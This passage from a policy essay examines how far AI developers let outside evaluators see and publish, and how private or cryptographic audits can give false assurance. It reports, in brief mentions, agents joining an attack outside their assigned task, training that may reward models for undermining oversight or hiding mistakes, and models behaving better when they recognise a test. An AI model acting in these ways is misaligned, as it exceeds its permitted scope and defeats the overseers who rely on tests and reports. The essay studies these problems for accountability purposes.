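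Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that OpenAI thought he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. According to Scripps News, the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found all three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said there had been a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. It did not say what they had shared or with whom.

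Outsiders can't tell which account is right. If OpenAI's account is right, ordinary conversations between staff and evaluators can leak secrets, and an enclave would not prevent that. If the researchers' account is right, OpenAI used confidentiality as a pretext. Either way, the remaining employees have a reason to tell evaluators less, at least until OpenAI clarifies what they may share. In their letter, the researchers warned that their former colleagues had already become afraid to speak.

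Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR less than six weeks later.

### What the evaluators got

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, which means working out what a model is doing from its internal computations. Anthropic had already chosen Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator.

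The table compares the five arrangements. Some details of Apollo's arrangement come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. On his blog, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's descriptions of METR's and Goodfire's work.

| | METR at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI | Faculty at Anthropic |
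|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | First phase covers one training run | Four months | Six weeks | Unclear | Unclear |
| Access | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Code, data and checkpoints needed to check four agreed claims | A few models, at least one of them internal; selected safety tests and transcripts | Internals of models, including during training | Comparable to an employee's, with details still unsettled in October |
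| Choice of staff | Unclear | OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview; Apollo can suggest names | OpenAI approves Transluce's team | Unclear | Unclear |
| Redaction | Confidential information, under OpenAI's standard practice | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, under OpenAI's standard practice | Unsettled in October |
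| Publication | Report expected | Two reports | One report, with no results on internal-only models | Some findings, but the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Unsettled in October |
| Payment | None, under METR's own policy | Unclear | None; OpenAI covers computing costs | Unclear | Anthropic pays |

None of the four evaluators at OpenAI has the access Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators could read the company's Slack messages. OpenAI answered that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected the relationships to deepen.

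METR's agreement is also narrower than METR wanted. In October it had proposed a broad survey of ways a developer's models might misbehave. Mother Jones quotes METR's view that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

Anthropic gave six METR researchers roughly an employee's access in the same autumn that OpenAI gave METR less. Secrecy alone does not easily explain the difference, because Anthropic presumably has secrets as valuable as OpenAI's. METR had already worked with both companies. Anthropic may have trusted METR more, or it may have wanted to look more open than OpenAI.

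Mowshowitz also notes that none of the four projects at OpenAI checks whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. The projects therefore evaluate OpenAI's models and tests but do not audit the company. An audit would need the company's decision records, which are usually less useful to a rival than the checkpoints and training data that OpenAI agreed to show.

Goodfire's project is the furthest from independent oversight, since its main readers are the OpenAI researchers whose models it studies. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. At Anthropic, Faculty seems to fail the open letter's condition about other commercial business, because Accenture already has a partnership with Anthropic.

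### Which restrictions would outlast the secrets

Some of these restrictions would lose most of their purpose if nothing an evaluator learned could reach a competitor or a spy. OpenAI would have little reason to screen assessors for security risks, and Anthropic would not care whether an evaluator also worked for Google. The cooling-off periods for assessors in OpenAI's protocols would probably become unnecessary too. These rules fit the view that confidentiality is the real obstacle, and they are also fairly easy for evaluators to accept.

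OpenAI's control over interviews fits that view less well. An employee might describe a valuable training method to an assessor, but Apollo's team can already read relevant code and training data. OpenAI may instead worry that an employee will criticise the company, or it may want to protect busy staff from interruptions. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, so how often OpenAI refuses will be informative.

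Apollo also agreed not to publish what an employee says in an interview unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The redaction clause already covers OpenAI's secrets, and this rule would be useful to OpenAI even if it had none. The rule can prevent honest errors, because an employee may be wrong or know only part of the story. But it also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of a true and damaging remark. Apollo reduced that risk by securing the right to tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm a statement.

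The ban on publishing Transluce's results about internal-only models has a stronger commercial reason, because early news of a product can help a rival. But a company could address that by delaying publication until the model's release. Withholding a simple result, such as how often the model deceived its testers, would be harder to justify for a model that the company never sells, since internal models can still cause harm. After the Hugging Face breach became public, METR's August report discussed the behaviour of one internal model, so OpenAI can tolerate some publication about such models, at least once the news is out.

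If OpenAI were worried only about trade secrets, it would also have much less use for a right to redact all "non-public information". Apollo's agreement forbids OpenAI from redacting findings simply because they are unfavourable, but someone has to read the full text to know whether OpenAI is obeying that rule. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can check the redactions but belongs to the organisation under assessment. OpenAI could show more convincingly that it was hiding only trade secrets by sending the same text to a regulator legally bound to keep it secret.

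In July, OpenAI kept the question of how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training out of the investigation. In November, it agreed to let METR study its largest reinforcement learning run and Apollo examine whether training had rewarded models for undermining oversight. Its training methods were presumably just as valuable by then, so secrecy had not made this kind of access impossible. OpenAI had had time to prepare and was under more political pressure. California sued the company in November, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

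The lawsuit gives OpenAI another reason to be careful. Redacting a finding could keep the state's lawyers from learning what to ask for, although OpenAI would still have to produce the finding if the judge ordered it.

### When the secret is also the evidence

Sometimes the same fact would both help a competitor and show that a model is dangerous. A developer that withholds it may be trying to keep it from competitors, hide the danger, or both.

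OpenAI has good reason to protect the agents' unedited reasoning, for example, because rivals could use large amounts of it to train an imitation of the model. A hundred short quotations would be far too few for that, although a single one might reveal a useful technique. For readers of the METR report, the quotations were also the most direct evidence of why agents joined an attack they recognised as outside their assigned task. A paraphrase can preserve the meaning, but readers have to trust the person who wrote it.

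Figures about how long agents work raise the same difficulty. A competitor could use them to estimate what a model can do and how much it costs to run, while an overseer could use them to judge how much an agent might do before anyone noticed. In May, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommended that evaluators report running times, attempts and costs, subject to security and confidentiality. If the figures OpenAI removed in August were of this kind, it had a plausible commercial reason for removing them, but readers also lost a way to judge how serious the breach was.

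Giving assessors access to Slack is harder still, because the secrets and the evidence are mixed together. A discussion of a new training method might be a few lines above an engineer's warning about it. OpenAI could let assessors search for messages about a particular incident and have someone remove the technical details first. But if an OpenAI employee removed them, the assessors would again depend on the company's judgment about what was secret.

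Apollo may face the hardest version of this problem. If it found that a training reward had taught a model to hide its mistakes, describing the reward would reveal part of OpenAI's method to rival developers, who would also need the description to avoid the same error. If OpenAI redacted the description, readers couldn't tell from the redaction whether the company was protecting its method or concealing its error.

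A company's refusals can still be informative if evaluators are allowed to report them. Transluce, whose team starts work in early December, plans to publish a list of what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how each refusal affected its conclusions. Readers would learn little about OpenAI's motives from a refusal to share training code, but fear of competitors would be a much less plausible reason for refusing to say whether staff had followed a published safety rule.

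## Whether privacy-preserving audits would give false assurance

A weak audit can leave people worse informed than no audit, because they may stop asking about a model once they hear it passed. Goodman and Trehu (2022), in *AI Audit Washing and Accountability*, warned that AI auditing could become "audit washing", in which a company gains credit or protection from criticism that the facts don't justify. Privacy technology could make this worse by hiding the details that would expose a weak audit. But it could also let a demanding auditor test models that developers would otherwise keep closed, so the danger depends mainly on who chooses the tests and who sees the results.

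### How an audit can mislead without a false statement

The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* describes how HireVue advertised that its AI hiring product had passed a civil rights audit. Critics questioned the auditors' independence and how much of the product they had examined, but people had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to read the result. In another case, Google gave the US Federal Trade Commission a privacy assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although several courts had ruled against its services in the same period. Such assessments measure a company against its own goals rather than an outside standard, so a company can pass one while breaking the law.

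An accurate result can also distract from a more important question. Raji and colleagues cite Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that claimed 100% accuracy across all demographic groups. Even if the claim was true, it did not show whether Clearview had collected its photographs of faces legally, which was the subject of legal action in California, Illinois and the European Union.

Later researchers have found that audit standards can themselves contribute to false assurance, although Goodman and Trehu hoped that clearer standards would help. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examines audits of software that helps forensic laboratories interpret DNA evidence. It argues that a standard can lend credibility to audits that comply with it on paper but don't achieve what its creators wanted. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, add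 that standards written by the industry lack credibility, and that a company's internal auditing "easily becomes safety-washing".

Cryptography adds a new difficulty because a correct proof of a narrow claim can look like a much broader guarantee. Suppose a developer proves that its model refused 99% of 1,000 questions about weapons. The proof doesn't show whether the questions were hard, whether the model would refuse if someone rephrased them, or whether it would help with a cyberattack. A customer who reads "cryptographically verified" on the developer's website may not notice these gaps. If the questions stay secret, an expert also can't object that they were too easy, as she could if an ordinary auditor published them.

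### When the developer picks the claim

If a dangerous model has a 30% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has about a 97% chance of passing at least one (1 − 0.7^10). The developer can then publish a valid proof of that pass without disclosing the failures.

A proof that a model passed a test is equally valid whether the developer named the test beforehand or picked it after seeing the results of many, but in the second case the pass tells you almost nothing. Suppose a safe model would pass each test 90% of the time and a dangerous one 30% of the time, and you initially think the model is equally likely to be either. If the developer named a single test beforehand, a pass should raise your confidence that the model is safe to 75% (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3)). If the developer could pick any pass from ten tests, your confidence should rise only to about 51%, because even a dangerous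 model would nearly always pass at least one.

Real tests overlap, so a model that fails one will often fail others, and the developer would have fewer than ten independent chances. But the developer could create more by changing the pass mark or trying different versions of the model. ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* argues that a company paying for a fairness audit has similar freedom, because there are dozens of ways to measure fairness and many of them conflict. The auditor may feel pressure to choose one that the client will pass.

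### Fairwashing

A company can also pass off an unfair model as fair by giving a misleading explanation of how it works. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed how easy this can be. They trained a model on 1994 US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and measured unfairness as the gap between the shares of men and women labelled as high earners. In the group whose results they set out to explain, the model's gap was 13 percentage points. They then searched for a short list of if-then rules that imitated the model but looked fairer. The best list agreed with the model on 90.8% of cases, but its gap was only 5.8 points.

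A simpler example shows why close agreement offers little protection. Suppose a lender's model approves 150 of 500 men and 85 of 500 women, a gap of 13 percentage points. A set of rules that rejects 25 of those men and approves 11 more women has a gap of 5.8 points, yet it agrees with the model on 964 of the 1,000 applicants. An auditor who saw 96% agreement might accept the rules as a good description of the model and miss more than half of the bias.

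Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues also produced convincing excuses for individual decisions. For each of 2,634 women in the census data whom the model had rejected, they found rules that reached the same decision and showed no gap between men and women with similar records. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues found that misleading explanations can also work for new cases and other models, and concluded that they will be difficult to detect in practice.

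A zero-knowledge proof could correctly establish that the rules agree with the hidden model on 90.8% of cases and that the rules' gap is 5.8 points, but the model could still be unfair. The auditor could avoid being misled by having the proof measure the gap in the model's own decisions, which she can do without seeing the model. So the developer can fairwash a private audit only if it decides what the proof will measure.

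### When the developer supplies the inputs

A developer that knows the test data in advance can also mislead an auditor who measures the right thing. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that such a developer could obtain a valid certificate of over 99% accuracy for a model that got less than 30% right on fresh data of the same kind. The cryptography correctly proved that the model achieved its score on the audit data, and it could have confirmed that customers later received the same model. But the audit data were a poor guide to how the model would behave elsewhere.

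Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published schemes for certifying models privately and judged six of them at least partly vulnerable. That judgment is provisional for some of the six because their designers suggested using public datasets but didn't fully specify how an audit would work. The schemes certify properties such as accuracy and fairness, which are easier to define than chatbot safety, but a chatbot's developer could also tailor its model to an audit if it knew the questions.

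Manheim and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI. OpenAI had access to the questions and many of the answers without the public knowing. Even if a company never trains on such questions, it can use them to choose the version of its model that happens to score best.

The auditor's data can be unsuitable too. A lending model may treat men and women equally in a test dataset but not among actual loan applicants. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) points out that gathering their own data is expensive for auditors, and that a dishonest auditor could use that data to rig the test. It proposes letting the developer choose the initial data, then checking the model's fairness on real customers' queries. A developer that started with unrepresentative data would probably fail the later check.

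Company records are harder to check because an auditor can't draw a fresh sample of past events. Suppose a developer has had 100 safety incidents but loads the records of only 95 into an enclave. It can then prove that its staff fixed all 95 within a day. If the records were public, an employee who remembered one of the other five might notice it was missing. When nobody outside can read them, the auditor has to find the gap another way, such as by interviewing staff or checking system logs that the developer can't edit.

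### When the result stays private

A good test does little for the public if the developer can keep a bad result secret. Google's double-blind evaluation produced no public score, and OpenAI's testers have needed its approval to publish. New York City's experience suggests that companies can keep bad results private even when the law requires publication.

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and post it online. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. For example, if the tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. By a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 deserves investigation, but Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum.

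For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for the audits of 391 employers in late 2023. They found 18 audit reports, and only 13 of the notices that employers must also give job applicants. The other employers may have been complying with the law, because some may not have used such tools, and an employer largely decides for itself whether its tool is covered. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, which outsiders had no way to check.

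Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level. The tools in the published audits may have been fair, and the two findings are not directly comparable, since a tool can have dozens of ratios and fall short on just one. But several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although it may have stopped using the tool.

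Employers had a financial reason to hide bad results. The fine for not posting an audit was at most $547,500 a year, while a low ratio could help someone win a discrimination case worth much more.

The law's results improved little over time. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found only 116 public audits from the law's first 16 months and describe extensive difficulties in locating them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", partly because officials had reviewed compliance inaccurately, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A duty to publish audits needs a public list of the companies it covers and an authority that checks whether they comply.

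### What made pollution auditors more honest

The best evidence on how to improve audits comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where since 1996 highly polluting factories have had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The rules already looked strict. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report.

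The plants studied in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) chose and paid their own auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the trial, cost about 40,000. So many auditors were presumably not taking all the readings they reported.

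Working with the state's pollution regulator, Duflo and colleagues randomly moved about half of 473 plants to a new system for two years. It made four changes:

- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- **Payment.** A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever she reported.
- **Checking.** Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. An auditor who falsified ten readings therefore had about an 89% chance that someone would check at least one.
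- **Rewards for accuracy.** In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. The new system cut false reports by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring better people. Plants in the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for serious violations, so those plants risked the most if auditors reported honestly.

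Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one mattered. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries. Changing who pays the auditor doesn't solve one problem that the Gujarat audits share with AI testing. Plants knew the date of each audit and could run more cleanly that day, just as a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

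### The case for private audits

A verified fact, even a narrow one, is better than an unchecked broad claim. Without the proof about 1,000 weapons questions, customers would have only the developer's word that its model refuses dangerous requests. Readers who understand what the proof covers can only gain from it, provided they know that the developer didn't pick it from a larger set of proofs.

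The failures in Gujarat and New York also happened without any cryptography. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits in general have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. Private computation does better in one respect, because an auditor can't quietly adjust a score that an enclave has calculated and signed. In Gujarat, many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher.

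The strongest reply is that private computation can run tests the auditor chose. Luck and colleagues propose an audit that keeps the model private throughout. The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model, which hides the model but prevents the developer from changing it. The auditor draws fresh test data only after that. Luck and colleagues prove that a model that passes will also have the certified property, within a small margin of error, on new data of the same kind.

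If the developer sees the test data, as it normally does with a zero-knowledge proof, the auditor needs new data for every audit, which could be expensive when experts write the tests by hand. An enclave that hides the questions from the developer would let the auditor reuse them more safely. AVERI has already tested Gemini using questions it selected itself, without being able to see the model.

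This addresses most of the concern that developers will choose convenient claims or prepare for known questions. It helps much less with missing records or unpublished failures, because the developer can still decide what to hand over and what to release.

### Conditions for a credible private audit

An audit that met the following conditions would largely avoid the problems above. Cryptography could help meet some of these conditions, but others depend entirely on contracts or law.

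| Condition | What it prevents | What cryptography can add |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor fixes the claims, tests and pass marks in advance | Advertising one pass out of ten | A dated hash of the plan, which would expose later changes |
| The developer commits to a model before the auditor selects fresh test data | Preparing a model for known questions | The commitment itself, and an enclave to hide the questions |
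| A regulator or independent fund assigns and pays the auditor | Shopping for a lenient auditor | Nothing |
| A second auditor repeats some tests and checks the model in use | Careless or dishonest audits; models that behave well only in tests | Cheap repeat tests, and evidence that customers get the audited model |
| The auditor can cross-check company records against other sources | Leaving out damaging records | Logs that reveal later deletions, but not events that nobody recorded |
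| The auditor can publish failures and a list of every test, without trade secrets | Hiding bad results | A tamper-evident public record of each test run |
| The report explains in plain language what the audit did not cover | Mistaking a narrow result for a general one | Nothing |

Manheim and colleagues propose an independent board, like those in accounting, to keep the standards up to date, because a fixed standard would quickly become obsolete. The choice of auditors matters too. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024), a study of EU and UK laws on online platforms, warns that traditional audit firms could replace ambitious methods with standardised ones that fit tight timetables.

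Some of the conditions would be hard to meet soon. Random assignment requires a pool of auditors whom every developer can trust with its secrets, and few organisations now qualify. A regulator could start with a short approved list and let developers object to a particular auditor on security grounds.

The right to publish failures would be easier to grant, since it requires no new technology or additional auditors. A developer could agree before testing starts that the auditor will publish every test result, with only trade secrets removed.
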